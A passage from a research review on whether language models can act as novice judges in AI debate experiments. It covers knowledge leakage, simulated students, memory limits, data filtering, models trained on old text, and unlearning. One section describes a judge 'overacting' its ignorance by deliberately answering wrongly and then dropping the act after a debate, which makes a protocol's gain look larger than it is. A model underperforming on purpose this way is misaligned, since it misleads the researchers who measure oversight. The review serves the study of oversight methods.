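*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* comes closest to a direct test. In it, GPT-4o judged debates using personas with the human participants' backgrounds and COVID-19 beliefs. It was right up to 78.5% of the time with these personas, compared with 69.8% without them and 70.1% for the people. The personas did not bring its verdicts closer to the people's, as GPT-4o agreed with the human judge on 66.1% of debates with a persona and 67.9% without one. However, the personas described what people believed and did not include an instruction to ignore what the model knew.

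There is reason to expect leakage in debate too, since it appeared in several quite different tasks and a debate verdict, like a forecast, depends on which answer seems more probable. But a debate also gives the judge arguments, and strong ones might outweigh a small leak. Nobody has measured how much leakage occurs in debate, but the effects of a given amount are easy to calculate.

Suppose leaked knowledge settles a share L of the questions correctly, whatever the debaters say, and the judge relies on the arguments for the rest. If a judge without the knowledge would have an accuracy of *a*, the experimenter will observe

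observed accuracy = L + (1 − L) × *a*

If leaked knowledge settles half of the questions, a true accuracy of 60% with consultancy appears as 80%, and 75% with debate appears as 87.5%. The benefit of debate over consultancy shrinks from 15 percentage points to 7.5. The table shows the effect for other values of L, the share of questions that leaked knowledge settles. Each question has two options, so a judge who doesn't know the answer and has no help can only guess.

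| Questions settled by leaked knowledge | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate | Debate's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 60% | 75% | 15 points |
| 25% | 62.5% | 70% | 81.3% | 11.3 points |
| 50% | 75% | 80% | 87.5% | 7.5 points |
| 80% | 90% | 92% | 95% | 3 points |

Such an experiment makes oversight look more accurate than it is and the choice of protocol look less important than it is. Smaller differences are also harder to detect. If each protocol has its own set of questions, detecting the lead of 7.5 points takes about two and a half times as many questions as detecting the lead of 15.

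The unaided baseline can help correct for leaked knowledge. In the row for 50%, consultancy closes 5 of the 25 points between the baseline and perfect accuracy, or 20%, and debate closes 50%. These shares are the same in every row. But the correction works only if leaked knowledge settles the same share of questions under every protocol.

A strong model may not be able to judge as if it did not know the answer, because an argument could remind it of something it would not have used otherwise. Two debaters offer more of these reminders than one consultant. Suppose a truly ignorant judge would be right 60% of the time with either protocol, but leaked knowledge correctly settles 30% of the questions in consultancy and 60% in debate. The observed accuracies would then be 72% and 84%, and debate would appear to lead by 12 points even though it gives an ignorant judge no advantage. Leakage can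 therefore produce a false benefit as well as hide a real one.

A leak can also change a verdict without settling the question. Suppose the arguments alone would leave the judge 45% confident in the right answer, while leaked knowledge favours that answer by odds of 3 to 2. The combined odds are (45/55) × (3/2), or about 1.23 to 1, so the judge becomes about 55% confident and gives the right verdict. Even a weak leak could decide close debates, where a protocol has the most room to help.

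### When a judge overacts its ignorance

A judge can also err in the opposite direction. If it predicts that a layperson would get the question about Venus wrong, it may choose Mercury on purpose. Suppose it knows the answers to 60 of 100 two-option questions, deliberately gets 40 of those wrong, and guesses on the other 40. It will get about 40 right. Someone who only guessed would do that badly less than 3% of the time. If debate then raises the judge's accuracy to 75%, the gain looks like 35 points, compared with 25 for a judge that started by guessing.

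People who start with a false belief can score below chance, as Carro and colleagues' human participants did before the debate. A score below chance therefore does not prove that the judge is overacting.

Overacting, in which a judge gets answers wrong on purpose to seem ignorant, is hardest to notice when it produces a believable score. Suppose a judge knows the answers to 60 of 100 two-choice questions and guesses on the rest. If it deliberately gets 30 of the 60 wrong, it will score about 50%, the same as a judge that knows nothing. After a debate, it can stop pretending, answer all 60 correctly and score about 80%, even if the arguments taught it nothing. The experimenter would find no sign of leakage in the unaided baseline and would credit debate with a 30-point gain.

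None of the model studies described here reports a judge that fell below chance in this way, so this part of the argument is inference. The Hangman players show that people can overact, and one result from Asai and colleagues suggests that models might too. After GPT-4o had restated its cutoff, it dropped its usual answer on 77.2% of questions but chose the answer that fitted the cutoff on only 64.6%. So on about 13% of questions, it gave up the answer it knew but did not choose the one that someone at that date should have given. With the basic instruction, this happened on about 6%. The model may have been trying too hard to seem ignorant, or it may only have been confused.

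### Testing a judge for leakage

An experimenter could test whether a judge is using its own knowledge of the answer by running empty debates, in which each debater only repeats its answer. On two-option questions that do not mislead laypeople, a judge without that knowledge should be right about half the time. Accuracy well above or below that would suggest that the judge is using what it knows. This test uses the same format as the real debates, but it misses any knowledge that the judge uses only when an argument reminds it. Asking the judge what it knows and reading its reasoning are poor tests, because the judge can use its knowledge without revealing it in either.

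Another approach is to change a detail that should not affect the answer. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) gave models US figures for interest rates, growth and inflation from 2005 and asked them to forecast the interest rate a year ahead, using no other knowledge from after May 2002. One version of the instructions gave the true date in 2005, and the other gave the same figures with a date in 2030. A model that followed the instructions should make the same forecasts in both versions. None of the tested models passed. Eliseev and Seleznev point out that passing would not prove that a model ignores the knowledge it was told not to use.

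In the debate about Venus, an experimenter could give both planets invented names and leave the arguments otherwise unchanged. If the judge then chose debater B much less often, its knowledge of the real planets probably affected its original verdicts. The new names might also change a layperson's verdict, since many people know that Mercury is close to the Sun. The arguments would therefore have to state everything a layperson is likely to know about the planets.

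For debates about recent events, the experimenter can follow Li and colleagues in using two judges whose training data end at different times. The judge with the earlier cutoff does not know about events between the two cutoffs, while the other has to judge as if it did not. The experimenter can then use debates about events after both cutoffs to check whether one judge is better even when neither knows the answer.

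These tests check whether the judge is using knowledge it should not use. A judge could pass them all and still not behave like a layperson, for example by ignoring the point about the Sun's gravity that would convince many people. To find out how often laypeople would choose Mercury, the experimenter has to show some of them the same transcript.

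## Can a strong model reason and remember like a novice?

A strong model judging a debate might manage to ignore what it knew about Venus, but it would still follow both debaters' arguments more skillfully than many people, who lack some of its reasoning ability as well as its knowledge. The model can't imitate weaker reasoning just by leaving something out of its answer. It has to make the mistakes a novice would make.

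A pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit in a column from the larger one will answer 63 to 82 − 25 instead of 57, but will get 87 − 25 right because it needs no borrowing. On a test of 20 subtractions, ten of which need borrowing, the pupil scores 50%. A model that answers ten random questions wrongly also scores 50%, but about five of its mistakes will be on questions the pupil can do. A teacher could not use the model to find out whether an explanation of borrowing works.

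Most research on this problem comes from education, where simulated pupils could help to train teachers and test lessons. In *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe a "competence paradox" in which researchers ask models trained to be broadly capable to behave like someone who is not. They want a simulated learner to apply its misconception wherever it is relevant, to make the same kind of mistake on similar problems and throughout a conversation, and otherwise to perform at the learner's level. They also grade simulators by how fully researchers specify what the learner knows. A model told only to judge a debate like a layperson would get the lowest grade, while simulators fitted to records of real learners get the highest.

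### Simulated pupils on a reading test

Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, compared models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged 8 to 11, who gave 71,789 answers to 750 questions about 156 texts. They split the pupils by class into two halves. The models had to imitate one half, which got 68.7% of its answers right. The other half, which got 66.1% right, served as a baseline for how closely a second group of real pupils would match the first.

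Balog and Bakken instructed six models to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old, with a reminder that the pupil might not always be right. The models scored between 95.6% and 98.5%. Translating the instructions into Norwegian hardly changed the scores of the two models tested this way. More capable models' scores were further from the pupils' scores. For example, GPT-4o-mini scored 95.8% and GPT-5.4 scored 97.4%.

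Telling a model to play a weaker pupil doesn't reliably make it perform like one. Balog and Bakken told two models to play a below-average reader who gets about two questions in three right. Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite came within about 7 points of the pupils' average, but Llama-3.3-70B stayed 28 points away. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, tried similar instructions with more than 20 models on medical, reading and mathematics exams, and accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. They also asked the models to predict how hard people would find each question. The rank correlation between predicted and real difficulty averaged only 0.28, which suggests the models would have trouble getting the same questions wrong as people do.

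Balog and Bakken's own solution was to give the model a small memory. The model first reads the text and writes down at most four facts. The program then deletes the text, and the model answers each question from those facts alone. The limit of four comes from psychologists' estimates of how many items an adult can hold in working memory. In a second version, which imitates a pupil scanning for an answer, the model sees the question first and writes down at most two facts.

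The table compares these readers with the first half of the pupils. The spread column uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two groups' scores have the same distribution. The last column shows how well the simulated pupils' ranking of the questions by difficulty matched the real one. Ranges cover the six models, except in the row with random mistakes, where they cover two.

| Simulated group | Distance from pupils' average | Difference in spread | Rank correlation of difficulty |
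|---|---|---|---|
| Other half of the pupils | 2.6 points | 0.006 | 0.85 |
| Random guessing | 30.9 points | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Models acting as pupils | 26.9 to 29.8 points | 0.63 to 0.77 | 0.15 to 0.29 |
| The same, with random mistakes added | 0.1 points | 0.09 to 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.09 |
| Four-fact memory | 3.1 to 12.9 points | 0.09 to 0.19 | 0.20 to 0.37 |
| Two-fact memory, question first | 22.6 to 28.1 points | 0.42 to 0.67 | 0.20 to 0.31 |

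For the row with random mistakes, Balog and Bakken changed correct answers to wrong ones until the average matched the pupils'. The resulting answers contain almost no information about which questions are hard.

The four-fact memory closed most of the gap in average accuracy and brought the spread of scores much closer to the pupils'. But it ranked the questions by difficulty barely better than random guessing did. Random guessing probably does this well because of the question formats. A guesser gets half of the true-or-false questions right but rarely ticks exactly the right boxes, and the pupils also found the tick-box questions hardest. Results were better on the 82 questions that required readers to connect or evaluate information, where the two-fact version reached a rank correlation of about 0.5 for both models that Balog and Bakken analysed this way.

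The simulated pupils also fail for a different reason from real ones. They lack information because of the memory limit, whereas a child who has the whole text may still misunderstand it. Balog and Bakken acknowledge that their model chooses sensible facts and paraphrases them accurately, while a child may remember an irrelevant detail or get a fact wrong. They claim only that limiting the amount of information makes the results more realistic. The results were about as good when they kept four facts at random from a list of twelve.

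### What people and models forget

In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models. People could repeat 6.88 digits on average, while every model could repeat 20. Telling the models to imitate people in a psychology experiment made no difference on this task, and adding that people have limited memory brought only a few models closer to human performance.

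A memory limit worked better here too. The model could write notes in four labelled slots and then had to answer from the notes alone. This brought its scores closer to people's, especially on lists of digits and words. Results on longer texts varied, and the limit did not make Claude Opus 4.6's answers about a Wikipedia passage any more like a person's.

People and models made different mistakes even when their scores were similar. In wrongly recalled lists, people still gave the right number of digits 55% of the time. Models with the reminder about limited memory did so 87% of the time, often changing only one or two digits in the middle. Models with four slots tended to stop early, for example recalling 3 1 0 3 4 1 3 1 as 3 1 0 3 4. After one wrong digit, the next was also wrong 71% of the time for people, 56% for models with the reminder and 94% for models with four slots.

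Wang and colleagues also tested whether a forgetful model could predict which texts people would remember. They wrote four versions of each of ten fictional biographies, some with repeated facts and some with distracting ones. 100 people each read one and answered questions from memory. With four slots, the best model, Llama 3 8B, picked the more memorable of two texts about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The improvement was not consistent across models.

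### Keeping a mistake while someone argues against it

Models can write convincing mistakes when that is their only task. Keramati, Cao and Mohammadi (2026), in *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, had models write faulty programs, and experts in a blinded study found the errors functionally indistinguishable from students' errors. The models' errors were less like students' on the problems that students struggled with most. A simulated judge has a harder task because it has to stick to its mistake while a debater argues against it, and give it up only when a person would.

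Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, tested this with mathematics problems. They told seven models to play a student who had given a particular wrong answer, and then showed them a teacher's reply. The reply addressed the misconception behind the answer, addressed a different misconception, or said only that the answer was wrong. Do and colleagues expected a realistic student to switch to the right answer mainly after the first kind of reply, and measured this with

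selective flip score = F(targeted) − ½ (F(misdirected) + F(generic))

where each F is the share of cases in which the model switched to the right answer. On arithmetic problems, GPT-OSS-120B switched 96% of the time after a targeted reply, 94% after a misdirected one and 93% after a generic one, which gives a score of about 0.02. No model scored above 0.14 with instructions alone. The models seemed to treat any objection as a cue to solve the problem again, and those that could solve it without guidance had the lowest scores.

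The instructions gave the student's wrong answer but not the misconception behind it, so the models had to infer the misconception. Many of the stronger ones could. When asked to explain the wrong answer first, they often gave reasons that fitted the misconception, but then abandoned it after any objection. The experiment had no human students, some of whom might also give up an answer as soon as a teacher calls it wrong.

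This failure could hide a flaw in a debate protocol. In Irving and Askell's informal trial, the honest debater never corrected the layperson's misunderstanding of the question. If a simulated layperson behaved like these students, it would probably correct itself at the honest debater's first objection, so the protocol would appear to work.

Longer conversations seem to make such leaks more common. In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) examined 130 conversations between teachers and simulated children. Each conversation contained at least one reply that did not fit the child's assigned knowledge, so the sample can't show how often such replies occur. In the subtraction scenario, 66.9% of these replies showed knowledge or methods that the child was not supposed to have, which Xu and colleagues call competence leakage. They then put the teachers' questions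 to the models again, with and without the earlier conversation. In the same scenario, GPT-5.3-chat leaked 61.7% of the time without the earlier conversation and 88.3% with it. Testing a simulated judge with single questions may therefore underestimate leakage in a debate of several rounds.

More capable models generally leaked less in this study, but in Balog and Bakken's study they resembled pupils less. The difference may come from the instructions. Xu and colleagues gave their models a detailed profile of what the child knew and how the child reasoned, which a more capable model can follow more closely, while Balog and Bakken specified only a school year. The comparison also puts GPT-5.3-chat at a disadvantage, because it had already leaked on all of the repeated questions. More reasoning did not help, and in conversations GPT-5.5 leaked slightly more with high reasoning effort than with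 none.

### Training on novices' answers

Do and colleagues trained models to give up a mistake more selectively, using about 7,000 example replies in which a student changed the answer only after a targeted explanation. The score of the small model Qwen3-4B on arithmetic rose by 0.555. But GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples, so the training taught the model how the researchers think a student should respond, which may differ from how students do respond.

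Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StudentSim*, trained models to imitate 30 individual chess players, 15 learners of English and 15 mathematics students. They first trained Qwen3-4B on the pooled records of 100 to 200 other people in the same subject, so that it learned common mistakes, and then trained a separate copy on each person's own records. The chess copies predicted 51.5% of their players' moves. Maia2, a specialised model of human chess, predicted 45.4%, and GPT-5.4, which received each player's recent history in its prompt, predicted 23.2%. The advantage over GPT-5.4 was much smaller in mathematics, where the trained copies chose the same answer option as the student 63.8% of the time, compared with 61.2% for GPT-5.4.

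Yang and colleagues also tested how the copies responded to a tutor, but they counted only whether a copy moved to the correct answer. A copy got full marks for accepting an explanation that would have left the real student confused. To simulate a judge, researchers would also need to know which good arguments fail to persuade people and which bad arguments persuade them.

The table shows how much human data each remedy needs. Every one of them also needs human answers for checking the result.

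| Remedy | Human data needed to build it | Match with people |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to act as a novice | None | Usually far too accurate |
| Examples of people's answers in the instructions | Full answers from five people | Closer on the same task, no better on another |
| Memory limit | None, if the limit comes from psychology | Closer average scores, but different mistakes |
| Training on real answers | 7,800 to 100,000 pooled records, plus 73 to 1,000 per person | Closest match to individuals, but not tested on debates |

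The second row comes from Wang and colleagues, who gave GPT-5.4 examples of people's answers on two memory tasks. Examples of people forgetting digits made the model imitate digit forgetting more realistically, but did not improve its imitation of people forgetting words. An experimenter therefore can't assume that examples from one kind of debate will produce a realistic judge for another.

Training a judge on real verdicts could be expensive. The pool for the mathematics students held 23,400 records. That many verdicts would cost about $9,400 at the 40 cents per verdict in Parrish and colleagues' one-turn debates, or about $410,000 at the basic rate in Recchia and colleagues' main experiment. The 40-cent verdicts were hurried, so a model trained on them might not resemble an overseer who has studied a question carefully.

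### What a simulated novice judge would have to get wrong

The student who judges the online shop's program might lose track of the basket or be misled by debater B's true remark that the program almost always supplies one. A simulated student should make each mistake about as often as real students do.

A memory limit could make a model lose track, but a strong model allowed only four notes would probably use them to record the decisive steps of the argument. It could also restore a missing step from its knowledge of Python. A human judge who can scroll back through the transcript doesn't have to remember all of it, so deleting the transcript might give the model a difficulty that people don't have. Researchers have measured how well people and models remember lists, stories, maps and short texts, but none of these studies measured what human judges lose track of in a long debate, or whether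 a model with a limited memory loses track of the same things.

Even less is known about whether the same arguments mislead people and simulated novices. The closest evidence is how often they give the same verdict. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, giving a model judge a human persona raised its agreement with human judges from 52.2% to 64.7% in consultancy, but did not raise it in debate. Two judges can reach the same wrong verdict for different reasons, so these figures don't show whether the same arguments misled both.

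Giving a model a novice's mistaken beliefs is not enough to make it judge like one either. Carro and colleagues gave small open models true or false beliefs in several ways, including by adjusting the models' internal activity. The most effective combination of methods produced answers that fitted the intended belief 79% of the time. But with every method, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 8 to 11 percentage points after a debate, whereas people's accuracy rose.

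A more direct test could use Do and colleagues' three kinds of reply. An experimenter could find people who make a particular mistake about a question and give a model judge the same mistake. Both would then read a rebuttal of that mistake, a rebuttal of a different one, or a bare statement that they are wrong. If people changed their verdicts mainly after reading the rebuttal of their own mistake, but the model changed its verdict after all three replies, debates judged by the model would overstate how persuasive honest debaters are to people.

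## Can a model be built that really lacks the knowledge?

A model playing a novice often drops its mistake at the first objection because the right answer is still in its weights. A judge that really lacks the knowledge never received it or no longer holds it, so it has no stored answer to return to. An experimenter can create such a judge by hiding a text from it, asking about events that happened after its training, leaving a topic out of its training data, or training it further until it stops giving the answers. Hiding a text takes almost no effort, while leaving out a topic requires training a new model from scratch.

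### Hiding the text

Any model can judge a debate about a story that the experimenter hides from it, but the design fails if the judge read the story in training or can guess the answers without it. If the judge scores above chance without the story or the debate, that is a sign of one of these problems, but the experimenter can't tell which from the score alone.

If memory is the only reason a judge beats chance, a judge that scores 60% unaided on two-option questions remembers 20% of the answers and guesses the rest. A small sample can't establish this, because a judge that only guesses will score between 40% and 60% on 100 questions about 95% of the time. On 1,000 questions, the range narrows to between 47% and 53%. An unaided score of 50% doesn't prove ignorance either, because a judge could remember 20 answers out of 100 and, misled by tempting wrong options, get only 30 of the other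 80 right.

Badly written questions can also raise the baseline. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used a public set of four-option questions about sensitive biology. They found that always choosing the longest answer was right 46% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. For one test, they therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone.

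An experimenter can use the same check on a debate judge. If the judge does as well with the options alone as with the question added, the options contain clues. If it needs the question to beat chance, it may have memorized the story, or it may only be guessing from how stories usually go. Someone who has never read the story about the pilot might choose a familiar voice on the radio over low fuel because it makes a better plot.

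A model can't answer from memory if the documents are new or invented. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (Peng, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) uses questions about fictitious authors, whom no model could have read about before the experiment. But hiding a document withholds only that document's contents. A judge who can't see an article about superconductors still knows a good deal of physics, so the method suits fiction and private records better than specialist subjects.

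### Asking about events after the judge's training

A judge model can't have learned the outcome of an event that happened after its training data ended. The debaters may have the same limit, in which case the experimenter has to give them news reports. The debate then resembles one about a story hidden from the judge, except that the dates show the judge can't have seen the reports in training. This takes few resources, and the outcomes provide the answer key.

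The judge can still infer likely outcomes from earlier trends. In the study by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.1 forecast events it could not know about somewhat better than always answering 50% would. It may have relied on general patterns, such as that wars rarely end by a given date and most proposed laws fail. Experimenters can balance the outcomes so that always answering "no" does no better than chance. But laypeople also know that wars tend to last, so experimenters should still measure the judge's unaided performance and compare it with that of laypeople.

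The date when a model's knowledge ends is also uncertain. Li and colleagues, for instance, list DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff as December 2024 in one table and January 2025 in another. Eliseev and Seleznev avoid the term "cutoff" because it is vague and often doesn't mark the point after which a model knows nothing. They consider it safer to use only events after the model's release, but this leaves few events to choose from. A year after a release, an economist has only four new quarterly growth figures to ask about.

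The most capable models tend to have the latest cutoffs and therefore the fewest usable questions. Comparing several judges reduces the supply further, because the events must come after every judge's cutoff. Li and colleagues' nine models had cutoffs between April 2024 and January 2025, so the main comparison left out events from those nine months. Researchers also can't reuse the questions with a new model that was trained on news of the events.

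The judge's knowledge of current events also falls behind that of ordinary people as time passes. Eliseev and Seleznev point out that a model used long after its release lacks the context for the current period that it had for earlier ones. In a debate about a new law, a layperson would usually know who is in government, but the judge might not. The experimenter can provide a summary of recent news, but the summary may leave out something that every layperson knows.

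### Leaving a topic out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents about biology relevant to biological threats. They first searched for documents that contained at least two terms from a list of about 6,000. For some versions, they removed all of these documents, about 8% of those in the main stage of training. For others, they used a small classifier to identify the harmless documents among them and kept those. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation, so nearly all of the computation goes into training a new model for each topic.

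The version with the strictest filter scored 35% on the multiple-choice questions that remained after the check for clues, compared with 43% for an unfiltered model. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the others, the filtered one scored 24%, about the same as guessing, and the unfiltered one scored 36%. Their average scores on general tests hardly differed (55.5% against 56.1%). A debate judge always compares competing answers, so the multiple-choice result is the better guide to how well the filtered model could judge without the debaters' help. That result is still 10 points above chance.

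The filtered models could use the missing information when someone supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from summaries of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for non-experts without the summary and trivial with it, and the filtered models did well when they could read the summary. A debate judge needs this ability because it has to learn from the debaters.

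O'Brien and colleagues also tried to give the models false beliefs by adding documents with deliberate mistakes to the training data. This brought no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores. They suspect that the documents helped the models guess by making them more familiar with biological concepts, but didn't give them a coherent set of false beliefs. Researchers who want a judge with a layperson's misconceptions would therefore need to do more than add incorrect documents to the training data.

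These models can't yet judge a debate. O'Brien and colleagues did not train them to follow instructions or hold a conversation, and tested them only on single questions.

### Training a model only on old text

A model trained only on old text lacks knowledge of later discoveries. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. This model should not know how long Venus takes to rotate, which astronomers first measured by radar in the 1960s, so it is a candidate to judge the debate about Mercury and Venus. But it would probably start with a false belief that few laypeople hold today, because astronomers in 1930 believed that Mercury always turns the same face to the Sun and so takes 88 days to rotate. Debater B would also have to explain what radar is.

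In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. They asked it and four other models about 1,744 historical events. The table shows the share of events each model described correctly, whether or not it gave the right year, and accuracy on easy school science questions. For the science questions, they used versions of talkie, GPT-1900 and TypewriterLM without conversational training.

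| Model | Text up to | Parameters | School science | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.3 billion | 33.9% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 30.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

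Little knowledge from after the cutoff seems to have leaked into these models, but the smaller ones also have very little knowledge of earlier events that their training data should have covered. talkie has the most knowledge from before its cutoff and also the most leakage from after it. Levine and colleagues found that it has knowledge of the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM, one of them about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals and other series that were catalogued under the year the series began rather than the year of the volume. They expect leakage to become a bigger problem as these models grow.

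The models are also weak for reasons other than missing knowledge. Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, scored 77.4% on the same science questions. Old books reach the training data through software that reads scanned pages, often badly. Levine and colleagues found that models learned only 30% as efficiently from such text as from human transcriptions, or 70% after simple cleaning. Modern language is also difficult for the models. When Luo and colleagues rewrote questions about everyday situations in the style of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36% to 40% and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%. A model whose training text ends in 1913 may therefore misjudge a modern debate simply because it has trouble with the prose.

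An experimenter needs a comparison model to separate these causes. Levine and colleagues trained one on modern web text, with the same design and amount of computation as talkie. On average, talkie did worse than the modern model, but leaving out questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the difference. Running the same debates with both models as judges would show how much modern training data changes the verdicts, although the two sets of training text would still differ in quality.

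Teaching such a model to hold a conversation can also bring in modern influence. Levine and colleagues used old etiquette manuals and encyclopedias for the first stage of this teaching, but then had Claude models rate talkie's replies and chat with it. After such training, an earlier version of talkie answered in the style of an internet list. Luo and colleagues instead took almost every word in TypewriterLM's example answers from an old source text.

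Even then, the models write poorly. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained only on historical text did best at recognising which answers fitted a period, measured by the probability they assigned to each answer. They could not compete with commercial models at writing such answers. An experimenter might therefore do better to compare the probabilities such a judge assigns to the two debaters' answers than to ask it for a written verdict.

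Models with more recent cutoffs would be closer to today's laypeople. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) describes a series of yearly models starting in 2000. The researchers made each one by training the previous year's model on new text, which takes less compute than starting again every year. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) adds versions that follow instructions, beginning with one limited to text up to 1999. The developers acknowledge that the date limit makes these models weaker than current ones. According to Luo and colleagues, the largest model in any such yearly series has 4 billion parameters.

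### Can the judge work out the missing facts?

A model that has never read about a topic may still know enough about related ones to work out some answers. This could explain part of the 10 points by which O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model beat chance. The filter may also have missed some documents, or the model may have ruled out implausible options. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

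talkie provides a clearer case, since it should have read nothing about digital computers. Levine and colleagues showed it some short Python programs, including one that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. talkie wrote the decoding program by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. The model had 100 attempts at each problem, and all its correct programs were either one line long or small changes to the examples. Still, it had worked out from a few examples how to reverse a procedure in a language it had never read.

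These are small models, and a stronger one would probably infer more from what it knows. Laypeople also draw conclusions from what they know, so this is a fault in a judge only when the judge relies on specialist facts that laypeople lack. An experimenter could leave out neighbouring topics as well, but that might also remove things most people know.

### Unlearning

Unlearning starts from a finished model, so it avoids the cost of training a new one. The experimenter collects examples of what the model should forget and of what it should keep. As Peng and colleagues explain, most methods then adjust the model's weights to minimise some version of

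−*a* × L(forget) + *b* × L(keep)

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text, and *a* and *b* set the balance between the two aims. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 90%, the loss is −ln(0.9), or about 0.11. At 1%, it is about 4.6. The minus sign means that training raises the loss on the material to forget, while the second term keeps it low on the rest. Because the loss has no upper limit, training can keep raising it after the model has forgotten enough, and this can damage unrelated abilities. Some methods avoid this by training the model to give different answers.

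*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) defines successful unlearning as producing a model that behaves like one retrained from scratch without the material. Many unlearned models stop giving the answers but fall short of this standard because they relearn the answers after a little further training. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), models relearned quickly after standard unlearning. Fresh models trained to imitate the unlearned ones relearned much more slowly, but this method requires another training run. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* and *BLUR* (2025) report that unlearned models partly recover the knowledge even after training on harmless or loosely related text. O'Brien and colleagues found the same with a method that suppresses a topic in a finished model, whereas models never trained on text about the topic still lacked the knowledge.

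An unlearned judge may need some training in judging debates, and that training might restore some of the knowledge that unlearning suppressed. Experimenters therefore have to test the judge's ignorance after the last round of training.

### When an unlearned judge can't use the evidence

Unlearning can also leave a judge unable to use a fact that a debater gives it. Peng and colleagues applied six unlearning methods to two models, then asked about the removed facts with the correct answer included in the prompt. On the smaller model, Gemma-2B-IT, scores fell by 15.5% to 100%, depending on the method. In one randomly chosen example, five of the six versions failed, one of them producing only a repeated meaningless syllable.

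An experiment with such a judge would underestimate how much debate helps a layperson. An honest debater could quote the decisive fact, and the judge would be unable to take it in, though a layperson could. The judge might still take in a false claim, since nobody trained it to forget that claim.

Peng and colleagues largely solved the problem by adding a third term, which keeps the model's answers close to its original ones when the prompt contains the fact. With three of the methods, average scores rose from 0.54 to 0.98 out of 1 on Gemma-2B-IT and from 0.62 to 0.97 on Qwen3-8B, and the models still forgot nearly as much. But this training supplied only correct facts, so a judge trained this way might learn to trust whatever it reads. An experimenter should also test it with false statements.

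Some methods teach a model to refuse questions about the removed material. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) describes how these refusals can be recognisable and can spread to related facts the model was supposed to keep. A person who knows little about planets can still give a verdict when a debater mentions Venus, so a model that refuses to give one does not resemble that person.

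### Novices made by unlearning

Song, Guo and Lin (2026), in *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, used unlearning to create a simulated student for people to practise teaching. They started with Mistral-7B and 2,074 multiple-choice questions about Python, and chose 16 common concepts for the model to forget. For each question in the forgetting set, they trained the model towards three plausible wrong answers. They then tested it on other questions about the same concepts.

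The original model got about 85% of the test questions right. Accuracy fell to about 75% when Song and colleagues used 10% of the questions on these concepts for unlearning, and to below 50% when they used 40% or more. They could roughly set the student's level by choosing what share of the questions to use. The training may also have taught the student misconceptions, since it rewarded plausible wrong answers. One student wrote that a Python command hides an error message for security, when it actually links the message to the original cause.

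Song and colleagues then retaught the students, either by training them on the original questions and answers or by having DeepSeek-V3.2 coach them in conversation. After each round of coaching, they trained the student on the conversation. Both methods restored part of the lost accuracy, but the students that had forgotten most remained furthest behind. The student that had misunderstood the command now chose the right answer and explained it correctly.

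The recovery may not have been the kind of learning a judge does. Song and colleagues did not teach the same material to a model that had never learned it, so the coach may have restored suppressed knowledge rather than supplied new knowledge. The student also improved through weight updates, whereas a debate judge normally only reads the transcript. DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrote the student's replies for grammar and tone, so the fluent explanations came partly from a model that knew the answers.

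Song and colleagues state in their abstract that unlearning produces more novice-like answers than prompting, but they report no such comparison and list it as future work. They also had no human students to compare the model with. The experiment shows that unlearning can lower a model's accuracy on a topic by a chosen amount, but not whether the model then makes the mistakes of a person learning Python.

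### Could an argument bring back removed knowledge?

If unlearning only suppresses knowledge, a debater might revive it by mentioning related facts. No published experiment seems to have tested this with debaters. The closest evidence comes from *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025), in which Shah, Hu and Le made four models forget either the Harry Potter books or facts about US senators. They then reworded questions to name more people or things connected with the subject, for example by replacing a pronoun with a character's name, without changing what the questions asked.

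The effect depended on the unlearning method. When the model was trained to answer with generic text, naming more related things raised the average rate of correct recall from 0.11 to 0.69. With a method that directly raises the loss on the removed material, naming more related things lowered recall from 0.13 to 0.04. Shah and colleagues think that the generic-text method leaves the connections between facts intact, while raising the loss does the most damage to the most connected facts. The increase to 0.69 is surprisingly large, since the correlation between connectedness and recall after the generic-text method was only 0.16 to 0.33, so this result needs to be replicated.

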